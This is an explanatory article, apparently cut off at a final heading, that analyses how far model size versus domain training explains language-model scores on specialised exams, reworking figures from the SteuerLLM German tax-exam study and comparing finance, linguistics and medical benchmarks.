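# Model size, training data and training method as explanations of how AI models score on specialised knowledge tests

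## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Developers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and they often test models on specialised subjects such as tax law, medicine or finance. Researchers disagree about how much of a score on such a test comes from size and how much from the data and methods of training. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found that a 28-billion-parameter model with tax-law training beat a general 72-billion-parameter model on German university tax exams, and they concluded that domain data matters more than size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 93 models from 19 developers about obscure facts and found that scores rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase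 in size.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two tests measure rather different abilities and "size matters" can mean several claims that can be true or false separately.

### Parameters, tokens and training

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The text collection used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. The model runs a stretch of tokens through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a probability for each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in that study) being the next one. The parameters are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets their values, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Li's models ranged from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion.

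Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At each position in an enormous body of documents, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. A model learns most of what it can recall about a tax code this way. Some developers then use continued pretraining, which takes a finished model and repeats the process on documents from one domain.

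Post-training comes after pretraining and teaches a model to follow instructions, answer in a given form or reason at length. It uses example answers and reinforcement learning, which makes successful answers more likely in future. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training gives it access to that knowledge. This is roughly right, but post-training can also add knowledge, for example through thousands of example answers about tax law.

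A model's recipe is everything about how it was trained, such as the data, the amount of training and the methods, but not the model's size. Much of the dispute concerns models of the same size with different recipes.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. (Nobody assigns an expert a subject such as tax law; the division of work emerges in training.) The size of a mixture-of-experts model can therefore mean its total parameters or its active parameters, which are those it uses for any one token. A model with 600 billion total and 40 billion active parameters is more than eight times larger than a dense model of 70 billion by the first count, but much smaller by the second. A study that compares the two has to choose which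 count to use.

### What the tests measure

A domain knowledge test is a set of questions whose answers depend on specialised knowledge, such as a professional exam. Many are multiple choice, which makes them easy to mark. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, and partial knowledge of a rule may be enough to eliminate two wrong answers.

Wind and colleagues collected 115 questions from written tax law exams at one German university, worth 1,035.5 points in total. Each reference solution consists of separate legal statements with their own point values. A second language model compares the answer with one statement at a time and awards full, partial or no credit, so an answer that cites the right statute but gets the arithmetic wrong still earns some points. The marks reflect citation, calculation and the structure of the argument as well as knowledge, and a low total does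 not show which of these was missing. The score also depends on how well the second model marks.

Short questions about single facts are at the other extreme. Some of Li's ask for the founding year of a particular institution, and others ask for the research subfield of a named computer scientist together with one paper, system, employer or co-author. A model cannot work out a museum's founding year by reasoning. Another model grades each answer as correct, wrong or refused. Wrong answers and refusals both earn zero, so a model whose post-training made it cautious can score lower than the knowledge stored in its parameters would allow.

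An answer is closed-book when the model produces it from its parameters alone, without search or documents. Closed-book tests are hard mostly because of long-tail facts, which appear in few training documents. Professional exams test both common and long-tail facts. For example, the standard rate of value-added tax is on thousands of web pages, while an exception to a filing deadline may be on only a handful.

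Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It raises a score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Earlier work cited by Li has shown that larger models memorise more of their training text, so contamination can also be mistaken for an effect of size.

### Why the size axis is logarithmic

The largest model in Li's comparison has almost 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. On an ordinary axis, nearly all the others would be crowded together at the left edge. On a logarithmic axis, equal ratios take up equal distances, so the step from 1 to 10 billion parameters is as wide as the step from 10 to 100 billion.

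Convenience is only part of the reason. Scores tend to rise by a similar number of points each time size multiplies, whereas nine billion extra parameters transform a model of one billion and hardly register in a model of 600 billion. Li's explanation is that facts differ enormously in how often they occur in text, so that each further step into the long tail takes a multiplication of capacity. The usual formula is a straight line on the logarithmic axis:

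score = slope × log₁₀(size) + intercept

The size slope is the number of percentage points a test score rises when parameter count grows tenfold. The invented example below has four models and two tests.

| Parameters | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20% | 20% |
| 10 billion | 28% | 20% |
| 100 billion | 44% | 60% |
| 1,000 billion | 48% | 40% |

The best-fitting line is the same for both tests. It starts at 20% and rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in model size, so the size slope is 10. On test A no model lies more than 4 points from the line, but on test B the 100-billion model lies 20 points above it and scores higher than a model ten times its size.

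Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.98 for test A and 0.67 for test B. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, which is 0.95 for test A and 0.45 for test B. The slope measures how much scores typically change with size, while R² measures how well size alone predicts them. R² also depends on which models a study includes. With the same scatter around the line, a study that spans a few million to a trillion parameters will get a higher R² than one that spans 10 to 70 billion, because size accounts for more of the total variation.

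The slope can also be used to express improvements in data or method as increases in size. The size-equivalent gain is how many times larger an ordinary model would have to be to match the improvement in score. If the slope is 10 and specialised training adds 5 points, the size-equivalent gain is 10^(5/10), or about 3.2. If the slope is 5, the same 5 points equal a tenfold increase in size. On a test where size has little effect, almost any improvement in training looks very large in these units, so readers need the slope to interpret the figure.

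### The early scaling law

The first precise results about model size concerned prediction error, usually called loss. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss for a text is the average over all its tokens.

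Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power of each of the number of parameters (N), the amount of data (D) and the amount of computation (C).

- for parameters, L is proportional to N^−0.076
- for data, L is proportional to D^−0.095
- for computation, L is proportional to C^−0.050

The exponents are small, so large increases in scale bring steady but small reductions in loss. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

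Each of these laws holds only where the other two quantities are not the bottleneck. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, distinguishes capacity-limited models, which are too small to absorb more data, from data-limited models, whose extra parameters are undertrained. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study concluded instead that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trace the disagreement to details of method that affect small models most. The most widely used formula since the Chinchilla study adds a floor, a level of loss that remains however large the model and its data become.

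### Why a lower prediction error does not fix an exam score

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have nothing to do with a specialised subject such as partnership taxation. A model can therefore lower its loss by improving on computer code and everyday prose without answering any more exam questions correctly.

A model scores a mark only if it assigns the correct option the highest probability. If the probability of the correct option rises from 5% to 30% while a wrong option stays at 40%, the model has improved but its mark is still zero. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, a 2024 paper, describes the same effect across whole tests, where accuracy can stay at chance level until loss falls below some critical value.

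The match between training data and test matters too. In the translation experiments of *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), more pretraining data always reduced the loss, but translation scores did not always rise when that data was a poor match for the task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores were noisy or flat, jumped suddenly, or got worse. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Some of the models had as few as 20 million parameters, so the 39% may not apply to large models and professional exams.

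Lourie, Cho and their co-authors rely on earlier experiments in which models with the same pretraining data and the same loss had the same capabilities, even when they differed in scale and architecture. Larger models could therefore plausibly score better by reaching a lower loss. But most exam comparisons are between models from different developers, which are almost never trained on the same data.

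Finally, post-training can change a model's score without changing its loss. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. The index covers general ability, so the same post-training might improve scores much less on a closed-book test of tax rules.

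Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss at OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The leading companies keep their parameter counts secret, so outsiders cannot work out how much of that drop came from larger models and how much from better training recipes.

### Three claims about size

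People who argue about whether size matters may be defending any of these:

1. Size predicts scores across developers.
2. A larger model from the same recipe scores higher.
3. Size brings more gain than better data or method.

Claim 1 is about correlation, so it can be tested by giving many models the same exam and checking how closely their scores follow a line when plotted against size. It could be true even if size had no effect by itself, because a company that can afford a huge model can usually also afford more data, longer training and more careful post-training. It could also be false while claim 2 is true. For example, ten developers' larger models might always beat their smaller ones, while differences in recipe separated the developers' scores by 20 points at any given size. Wind and colleagues describe something close to this on their tax exam, where larger models often did better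 within a family but parameter count did not reliably predict scores across families.

Claim 2 is causal, so the cleanest evidence comes from training models that differ only in size. In practice, researchers must decide whether to give the larger models more data. If the amount of data stays fixed, the larger models eventually become limited by data and the benefit of size looks small. If the data grows with the model, as developers usually prefer, researchers cannot attribute the whole gain to the number of parameters.

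Claim 3 compares the gain from a larger model with the gain from better data or training, and it can't be judged until the size of each change is specified. Comparing ten times the parameters with a slightly cleaner dataset is different from comparing twice the parameters with thorough training on tax law. The size-equivalent gain expresses both gains in one unit, but its value applies only to a particular test and range of model sizes. Better data and training can do a lot to make up for a smaller model on an exam that rewards method and form, but may do very little on a test of obscure founding years.

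## The German tax law exam study

Wind and colleagues write in a heading that "performance does not scale reliably with parameter count". They also published the size and score of nearly every model they tested, and these figures support about half of their case that data matters more than size. Among the general-purpose models, size predicts the score rather well. The tax-trained model scores far above what its size would suggest, but it is harder to say how much of that comes from learning tax law.

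### The exam and its marking

The SteuerEx test takes its questions from 18 written exams that the tax law chair at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) set between 2016 and 2024. They cover corporate tax, income tax, value-added tax, tax procedure, the taxation of partnerships and an introductory course on the fundamentals of tax law. SteuerEx excludes exams that relied heavily on tables, calendars or diagrams.

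Questions are worth between 1 and 67 points. The reference solutions break down into 752 legal statements worth between 0.5 and 13 points each. Every model received only the question text, with no statutes, search results or worked examples, so the test is closed-book. GPT-4o marked each answer using the question and the full solution.

To check GPT-4o's marking, Wind and colleagues had three people with a tax background mark 101 statements by hand. They chose mostly statements that GPT-4o had given partial credit, which are the hardest to mark. All three people marked the same 20 statements but gave identical marks on only 3, and the gap between the highest and lowest mark averaged 38% of the points available. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when markers agree perfectly and close to 0 when their marks have almost nothing in common, was 0.367.

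GPT-4o and human markers both gave usable marks for 59 statements. Kendall's tau, which measures how often two markers put a pair of answers in the same order, was 0.72. If ties are ignored, this means they ordered roughly 86% of pairs the same way. The paper describes this as agreement with the average human judgement, but only 20 statements had three human markers, so for at least 39 of the 59 the "average" is one person's mark.

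Random marking errors mostly cancel out over 752 statements, but a consistent bias does not. Tau was between 0.73 and 0.76 for each of the four models that the human markers assessed, which the authors take as a sign that GPT-4o does not favour any of them. But tau only compares how answers are ranked. If GPT-4o had given every SteuerLLM answer a tenth too much credit, perhaps because they were written like exam answers, SteuerLLM's tau would be the same.

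### How the team built the tax model

SteuerLLM started as Mistral Small, a general model from the French company Mistral AI. It is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before it. The team inserted eight new layers at intervals in the stack, which increased the model from 24 to 28 billion parameters. They copied the new layers' starting values from neighbouring layers and set some of these values to zero, so that at first the new layers passed their input through almost unchanged. They froze the original layers and trained only the new ones, along with the parts that turn tokens into numbers and back. The team wanted to add tax knowledge without damaging the model's general ability.

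Training consisted of continued pretraining on 6.3 billion tokens of relevant German text, some of it filtered from the web, and then post-training on about 1.5 million tax instructions with answers.

Software wrote much of this second set. Wind and colleagues began with about 1,800 real FAU exam questions. For each one, a program searched German tax sources on the web, ranked the passages by similarity to the question and passed the closest matches to a larger model, Mistral Large. That model either wrote an answer from the passages or marked them as insufficient. Each accepted answer led to three new questions, which went through the same steps. Five rounds of tripling turn 1,800 questions into about 437,000. The team removed duplicates, failed answers and answers based on fewer than three sources, leaving 485,092 of 605,717 question-answer pairs.

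One of these synthetic questions is how a business owner should book the private use of a company car. The answer compares a flat-rate method with a logbook, then gives the bookkeeping entries and the value-added tax. It teaches both the rule and what a good answer to this kind of question looks like.

The team made two other versions. They built Small-SteuerLLM by expanding an 8-billion-parameter model to 10 billion parameters in the same way. Open-SteuerLLM has the same design and size as SteuerLLM, but the team trained it without a private part of the data, which they cannot publish.

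The starting model is uncertain. The paper names it as Mistral Small 2409, with 24 billion parameters, but Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409* gives 22 billion. The 24-billion model is the later one that Mistral AI announced in *Mistral Small 3* (January 2025). The layer sizes also suggest the later model. According to the published configurations, the 2409 model has 56 layers of about 0.4 billion parameters each, so eight more would bring it to about 25 billion. Mistral Small 3 has 40 layers of nearly 0.6 billion each, and eight more bring it to 28 billion. If Mistral Small 3 was the starting model, nobody has published its score on this exam.

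### The scores

The table lists all 17 models in order of size, using the sizes in the paper. "Raw" is the share of the 1,035.5 points that a model earned. "Resampled" is the paper's main figure, a model's average score over many mock exams. Each mock exam is made by drawing questions at random, with repeats, until their points add up to 1,035.5. This procedure is meant to measure uncertainty.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Resampled score | Raw score |
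|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 5% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 12% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 8% | 11% |
| Ministral-8B | 8 | 13% | 15% |
| Small-SteuerLLM | 10 | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 12% | 14% |
| Mistral Small | 24 | 20% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 | 23% | 26% |
| Open-SteuerLLM | 28 | 23% | 30% |
| SteuerLLM | 28 | 28% | 33% |
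| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 18% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70 | 20% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 19% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 39% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | unknown | 22% | 27% |

The raw and resampled averages should be close, but for several models they are not. The resampling procedure can only finish with questions worth no more than the points remaining, so it changes how often each question comes up. Wind and colleagues acknowledge that this shifts the averages, by as much as 6.7 points for Open-SteuerLLM. They use the raw results to test whether two models really differ.

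All the scores are low. The average student earned between 54% and 63% in each of the six subjects, and SteuerLLM was below the student average in every one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much stronger. On a different test, Vals AI's *TaxEval*, the best model had reached 80% by September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs new models on that test because scores have saturated. FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg still accepts new entries through its *SteuerEx Benchmark* page, where GPT-4o marks the answers. But the questions are now in a public repository, so a newer model could score high partly because it saw them in training.

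### How well size predicts the score

The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the sizes and points that Wind and colleagues list. It leaves out the three tax-trained models and GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. That leaves 13 general models with between 3 and 671 billion parameters. The best-fitting line for their resampled scores is:

score = 12.2 × log₁₀(size in billions) + 0.8

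The correlation between the logarithm of model size and score is 0.94, so size accounts for about 88% of the variation in scores. No general model is more than about 4.5 points from the fitted line. SteuerLLM, with 28 billion parameters, scored 28.4%, almost 10 points above the 18.4% expected from the line and about twice as far from it as any general model. Scores on the line rise by 12.2 points for each tenfold increase in size, so an ordinary model would need about 6.6 times as many parameters, or roughly 180 billion, to match SteuerLLM.

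DeepSeek-R1 strongly influences this line because it is nine times larger than the next largest model. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.87 and the slope to 10, and SteuerLLM's size-equivalent gain rises to 12. The choice between raw and resampled scores matters less.

| Scores used | General models | Correlation | Size slope | SteuerLLM above the line | Size-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
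| Resampled | all 13 | 0.94 | 12.2 | 9.9 points | 6.6 |
| Resampled | 12, without DeepSeek-R1 | 0.87 | 10.0 | 10.9 points | 12 |
| Raw | all 13 | 0.94 | 14.1 | 12.1 points | 7.2 |
| Raw | 12, without DeepSeek-R1 | 0.87 | 11.6 | 13.3 points | 14 |

The uncertainty in SteuerLLM's score is an even bigger problem. The paper's 95% interval for that score is 24% to 33%, which gives a size-equivalent gain of about 3 to about 16 on the first line of the table. The study also includes no general model between 72 and 671 billion parameters, where most of these equivalent sizes fall.

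The correlation of 0.94 seems to conflict with the study's claim that size does not reliably predict scores, but the claim holds in the middle of the range. Among the five general models between 24 and 72 billion parameters, the larger ones did slightly worse. Gemma-3-27B scored 23%, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 19%. The correlation among these five is −0.43, though five models are too few for that number to mean much. On the fitted line, tripling a model's size adds about 6 points, and models of nearly equal size can differ by almost as much. At 8 billion parameters, for example, Llama-3 scored 8% and Ministral 13%. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide for choosing between a 27-billion and a 72-billion model, though it is a good one for choosing between 3 billion and 70 billion.

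Comparing models within one developer's series removes some of the differences in how the models were trained. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models scored 5%, 12%, 12%, 18% and 19% as size rose from 3 to 72 billion parameters, a gain of about 10 points for each tenfold increase in size, with a correlation of 0.97. The gains do get smaller, since the last step more than doubled the model's size but added only 1 point. Google's Gemma-3 models improved more steeply, from 11% at 4 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. These comparisons are not controlled experiments, because a developer can change the training data along with the size.

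### How much the tax training added

Part of SteuerLLM's lead over the line comes from its starting model. Mistral Small, the named starting model, scored 20%, about 3 points above the line for its size. SteuerLLM scored 8 points more, and its 4 billion extra parameters account for a little under 1 of those points, based on the line. That leaves about 7 points for the tax training, a size-equivalent gain of nearly 4. If the team really started from the newer Mistral Small 3, the gain from tax training could be smaller, because that model was probably better.

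The results for Open-SteuerLLM are less clear. On resampled scores it got 23%, the same as Gemma-3-27B, a general model of almost the same size with no special tax training. On raw scores it led Gemma by 30% to 26%. Wind and colleagues conclude that most of SteuerLLM's gain comes from their public data and methods. The raw scores support this conclusion, since Open-SteuerLLM achieved 7 points of SteuerLLM's 10-point gain over Mistral Small. On the resampled scores, which the paper's main table uses, it achieved about 3 of 8, which suggests the opposite. The difference between SteuerLLM and Open-SteuerLLM is not statistically significant (P = 0.19), so the value of the private data is also uncertain.

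SteuerLLM differs from Mistral Small in its extra layers, 6.3 billion tokens of German text and 1.5 million example answers, and the team also never tested these changes separately. A version with the same new layers but general training data would have shown how much the layers matter. A version with only the German text would have helped to separate knowledge of tax law from practice at writing answers. SteuerLLM gave many more partly correct answers than the small general models did, but only occasionally an excellent one. Better knowledge could produce that pattern, but so could learning to cite a statute and set out each step, because the marking scheme gives points for both.

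Researchers have since trained models on other specialised subjects with better controls, so the size of this one gain should not carry too much weight.

### Where the extra marks came from

The 115 questions are spread unevenly across six subjects. Fundamentals of tax law has 56 and corporate tax has 44. The other four subjects have three or four questions each, 15 in total, but these carry 505 of the 1,035.5 points. One question on tax procedure is worth 67 points.

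This makes the results by subject unreliable. In tax procedure, the paper reports SteuerLLM's score as 14% with zero uncertainty, because the interval comes from resampling only three questions. Wind and colleagues warn that these intervals can look narrow when the real uncertainty is large.

| Subject | Questions | Points | Mistral Small | Gemma-3-27B | SteuerLLM | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
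| Corporate tax | 44 | 234.5 | 18% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| Fundamentals of tax law | 56 | 296 | 29% | 38% | 41% | 62% |
| Tax procedure | 3 | 129 | 10% | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| Income tax | 4 | 189 | 26% | 22% | 24% | 32% |
| Partnerships | 4 | 66 | 10% | 24% | 18% | 35% |
| Value-added tax | 4 | 121 | 27% | 37% | 35% | 40% |

About four fifths of SteuerLLM's points lead over Gemma-3-27B comes from corporate tax. In the other subjects the two models are close, and Gemma is ahead in two of them. SteuerLLM scored 20 points more than Mistral Small in corporate tax and 12 more in fundamentals, but 2 fewer in income tax, where four long questions carry 189 points. The tax training clearly helped with the shorter questions that make up most of the exam, but there is much less evidence that it helped with long cases.

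The corporate tax results are also the best evidence for the authors' view. SteuerLLM matched DeepSeek-R1 on these 44 questions with one twenty-fourth of the parameters, and a match over that many questions is unlikely to be chance.

### Possible overlap between training and test

The 1,800 seed questions for the training data and all 115 test questions come from real FAU exams. Wind and colleagues removed 47,555 synthetic questions that were exact duplicates or overlapped with the seed questions, but they do not say whether they kept the 18 test exams out of the seed set. The test has about six questions per exam. At that rate, 1,800 questions would fill some 280 exams, so the seed set could easily include the test exams.

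If they were, the training set still would not contain the official solutions, because Mistral Large wrote the answers from web sources. But it could contain many questions about the same provisions and the same kinds of facts, each with a worked answer. This mild contamination would raise the score on these exams more than on a tax exam from elsewhere, and removing exact duplicates would not prevent it.

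Even with no overlap between training and test questions, SteuerLLM was trained on questions derived from the exams of one university, FAU, and then tested on exams from the same university. The paper lists this as a limitation because universities differ in how they write and mark exams, even though the tax law is national. Testing the model on another university's exams, or on exams FAU set after the team had collected its seed questions, would settle much of the doubt.

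### The largest model

DeepSeek-R1 has the best score and is the only model in the study with more than 72 billion parameters. Unlike the other general models, it is also a reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train it to write out long chains of working before it answers.

DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, while every other model could write at most 4,096. Its limit was higher because reasoning models sometimes ran out of tokens at the lower limit before they reached a final answer. The graders saw only the final answers.

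DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a partial check on how much the reasoning helped. It is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta that DeepSeek trained further on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It scored 20%, against 19% for Qwen2.5-72B, which does not reason at length. This suggests that reasoning did little to help models of that size with tax questions. However, the Llama-based model still had the lower token limit, and the team did not test the original Llama model.

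It is also unclear which parameter count to use for DeepSeek-R1, the only model on the list that the paper describes as a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters in total but uses about 37 billion for any one token. Using the active count instead of the total lowers the correlation between size and score across the 13 general models from 0.94 to 0.73. DeepSeek-R1 then becomes a mid-sized model with a score well above what its size would predict, rather than a huge model with roughly the expected score. The exam results cannot show which count is right for tax law, because that depends on whether knowledge is spread across all the experts or only the ones in use. The most useful missing comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same total and active parameter counts as DeepSeek-R1 but does not use long reasoning.

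## Other professional and academic tests across models

The German tax exam is one test from one university. Since late 2025, researchers have published similar comparisons in finance, linguistics, medicine, law, chemistry and water engineering. Larger models usually score higher in these too, but every comparison includes a small model that beats a much larger one, and how much size helps varies a lot with the kind of question.

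### Japanese finance exams

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) uses 321 questions from six Japanese certification exams held between May and August 2026. The exams cover accounting, auditing, tax law, financial planning, banking and bookkeeping. Of the questions, 193 are multiple choice, and the rest need a short answer, a completed form or an essay. The researchers tested 12 models without tools, each at its highest reasoning setting, and averaged three runs. Each exam counts for a sixth of the overall score, so one of the 24 questions in the Nissho bookkeeping exam carries almost four times the weight of one of the 93 in the accountancy exam.

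The proprietary models Claude Fable 5 (95.8%), GPT-6 Astra (93.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (88.8%) scored highest. Their developers do not publish parameter counts, so the size analysis uses only the nine open-weight models. These scored between 50.9% and 83.4%, and their scores had a correlation of 0.82 with total parameter count. Size therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation in their scores.

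Some models score far from what their size would predict. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.1%, 11 to 15 points more than MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 4, all trillion-parameter models about twice its size. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with further post-training, scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters. These two Kimi models are much larger than the trillion-parameter models and have the two highest open-weight scores, so much of the correlation between size and score probably comes from them. But they share one pretraining run, so they are hardly independent of each other as evidence about size.

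Sugiura and colleagues took every answer that scored below half marks in each model's first run and sorted these failures by main cause. Software identified answers that hit the output limit of 131,072 tokens. GPT-5.1 then classified the rest by the first error that made each answer go wrong: missing knowledge, misreading or bad reasoning, arithmetic, an incomplete or badly formatted answer, or a marking mistake. Missing knowledge was the most common cause, and arithmetic errors were rare. Models often explained the purpose of a legal provision correctly but could not list its requirements. Every model also scored higher when it could search the web, which is consistent with missing knowledge being a common cause of failure.

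As a check, one of the researchers labelled 30 failures by hand, five from each category, and agreed with the automatic labels on 26. All four disagreements were between two categories, missing knowledge and misreading or bad reasoning. Those two categories supplied 10 of the 30 failures, so the labels matched on 6 of those 10. Missing knowledge may well be the main cause of failure, but its exact share is uncertain.

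The answers that ran out of tokens also complicate the comparison with DeepSeek. Most came from five open-weight models, including MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4, two of the three larger models that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat. These models lost some marks because of the token limit rather than gaps in their knowledge of finance.

### Linguistic and literary analysis

Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026), in *The LALA Benchmark*, treat model size as a much less important explanation of scores. Eleven linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 open questions, each with an ideal answer. One question quotes a speech by Othello and asks how it shows his jealousy, although he is not yet jealous at that point in the play. Six of the question writers scored the answers of 17 models as 0, 1 or 2.

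Across all 17 models, parameter count and average mark correlated at 0.56 (p = 0.02). However, Foster and colleagues estimated the sizes of Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, because their developers do not publish them. These three models scored highest, so the correlation depends heavily on the estimates. Among the other 14 models, no correlation between size and marks was significant. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 51.1%, while DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion, scored 49.1%.

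The paper's abstract reports that model size had no significant association with partial credit. Partial credit is an odd measure of ability, because a better model raises some scores from zero to one and others from one to two, so its number of partial-credit answers may hardly change. Across all 17 models, size correlated at 0.70 with the number of full-credit answers and at −0.13 with the number of partial-credit answers.

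The 14 open-weight models also include two base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. Both scored below 3%. One of them, DeepSeek V3 Base, has 671 billion parameters, the most in the group, so its low score reduces the correlation between size and score for a reason unrelated to size. The marking has weaknesses too, because assessors could see the models' names and only one person marked each answer.

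### How much a small sample can establish

A correlation based on a handful of models is very uncertain. The usual way to measure the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For the nine models in the finance test, r = 0.82 gives z = 1.16, and the standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.36 to 1.96, and converting back gives correlations from 0.34 to 0.96. At the bottom of that range, size would account for 12% of the variation in scores. At the top it would account for 92%.

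The null result in the linguistics test is weak evidence against an effect of size, because it comes from only 14 models. With so few, a correlation below about 0.53 is not significant at the conventional 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of that size would miss it more than half the time.

These calculations also assume that the models are independent. The 14 models in the linguistics test come from only six families and have eight different sizes, so they provide less information than 14 unrelated models would.

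### Medicine: smaller and larger models from the same developer

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tried to reduce the effect of differences between developers by comparing a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers on 3,076 questions from four medical tests. The larger models scored 8.7 percentage points higher on average. Two of them were proprietary and had no published size. When the researchers replaced these two with open-weight models from the same developers, the gap fell to 7.2 points.

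The table shows the six open-weight pairs. The leads are calculated from the published accuracies, weighted by the number of questions in each test. The size ratios use total parameters.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model | Released | Size ratio | Lead of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | July 2024, April 2025 | 50 | 18.7 points |
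| Mistral AI | Ministral, 8 billion | Mistral Large 3, 675 billion | both December 2025 | 84 | 10.4 points |
| Google | MedGemma, 4 billion | MedGemma, 27 billion | both May 2025 | 6.8 | 6.6 points |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS, 21 billion | GPT-OSS, 117 billion | both August 2025 | 5.6 | 6.1 points |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | Qwen 3.5, 35 billion | March and February 2026 | 3.9 | 1.4 points |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash, 284 billion | V4 Pro, 1,600 billion | both April 2026 | 5.6 | 0.0 points |

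Nananukul and Kejriwal write that pairing the models holds training recipe and data roughly constant. That is doubtful for Meta, whose two models are nine months and a model generation apart and have by far the biggest gap in scores. Without Meta's pair, the average lead is 4.9 points. The researchers explain DeepSeek's gap of zero by calling V4 Flash a speed-optimised variant rather than a substantially smaller model, but by their own figures it has less than a fifth of V4 Pro's parameters. Both DeepSeek models score about 87%, so these questions may be too easy to separate them.

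Across the 12 models, the same figures give a correlation of 0.66 between score and the logarithm of total size (95% interval 0.14 to 0.89). The size slope is 4.8 points. Using active instead of total parameters lowers the correlation to 0.40. Total size was also the better predictor on the German tax exam, but both tests have too few mixture-of-experts models to show which count is right.

Scores differ more among small models than they do between most small models and larger models in the same family. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters scored 91.9%, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scored 67.5%. A hospital that has to run a model on its own hardware can therefore gain more from choosing the right small model than from moving to a larger one.

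Multiple-choice tests also seem to understate the advantage of size. When the researchers removed the options and asked for a written answer, the larger models' lead on the 2,576 questions that suited this format grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, with an increase in all six pairs.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) confirms the general trend in a much larger sample of 61 models, tested on 19 medical benchmarks with checkable answers. It gave each model a win rate, which measures how often the model does better than the others. The average win rate rose across the four size classes, from 0.373 for tiny models through 0.455 and 0.502 to 0.546 for large ones. But a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model reached 0.483, above the average for the next class up, while the 52-billion-parameter Jamba2 Mini, which counts as large, reached only 0.453.

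### Which questions gain most from size

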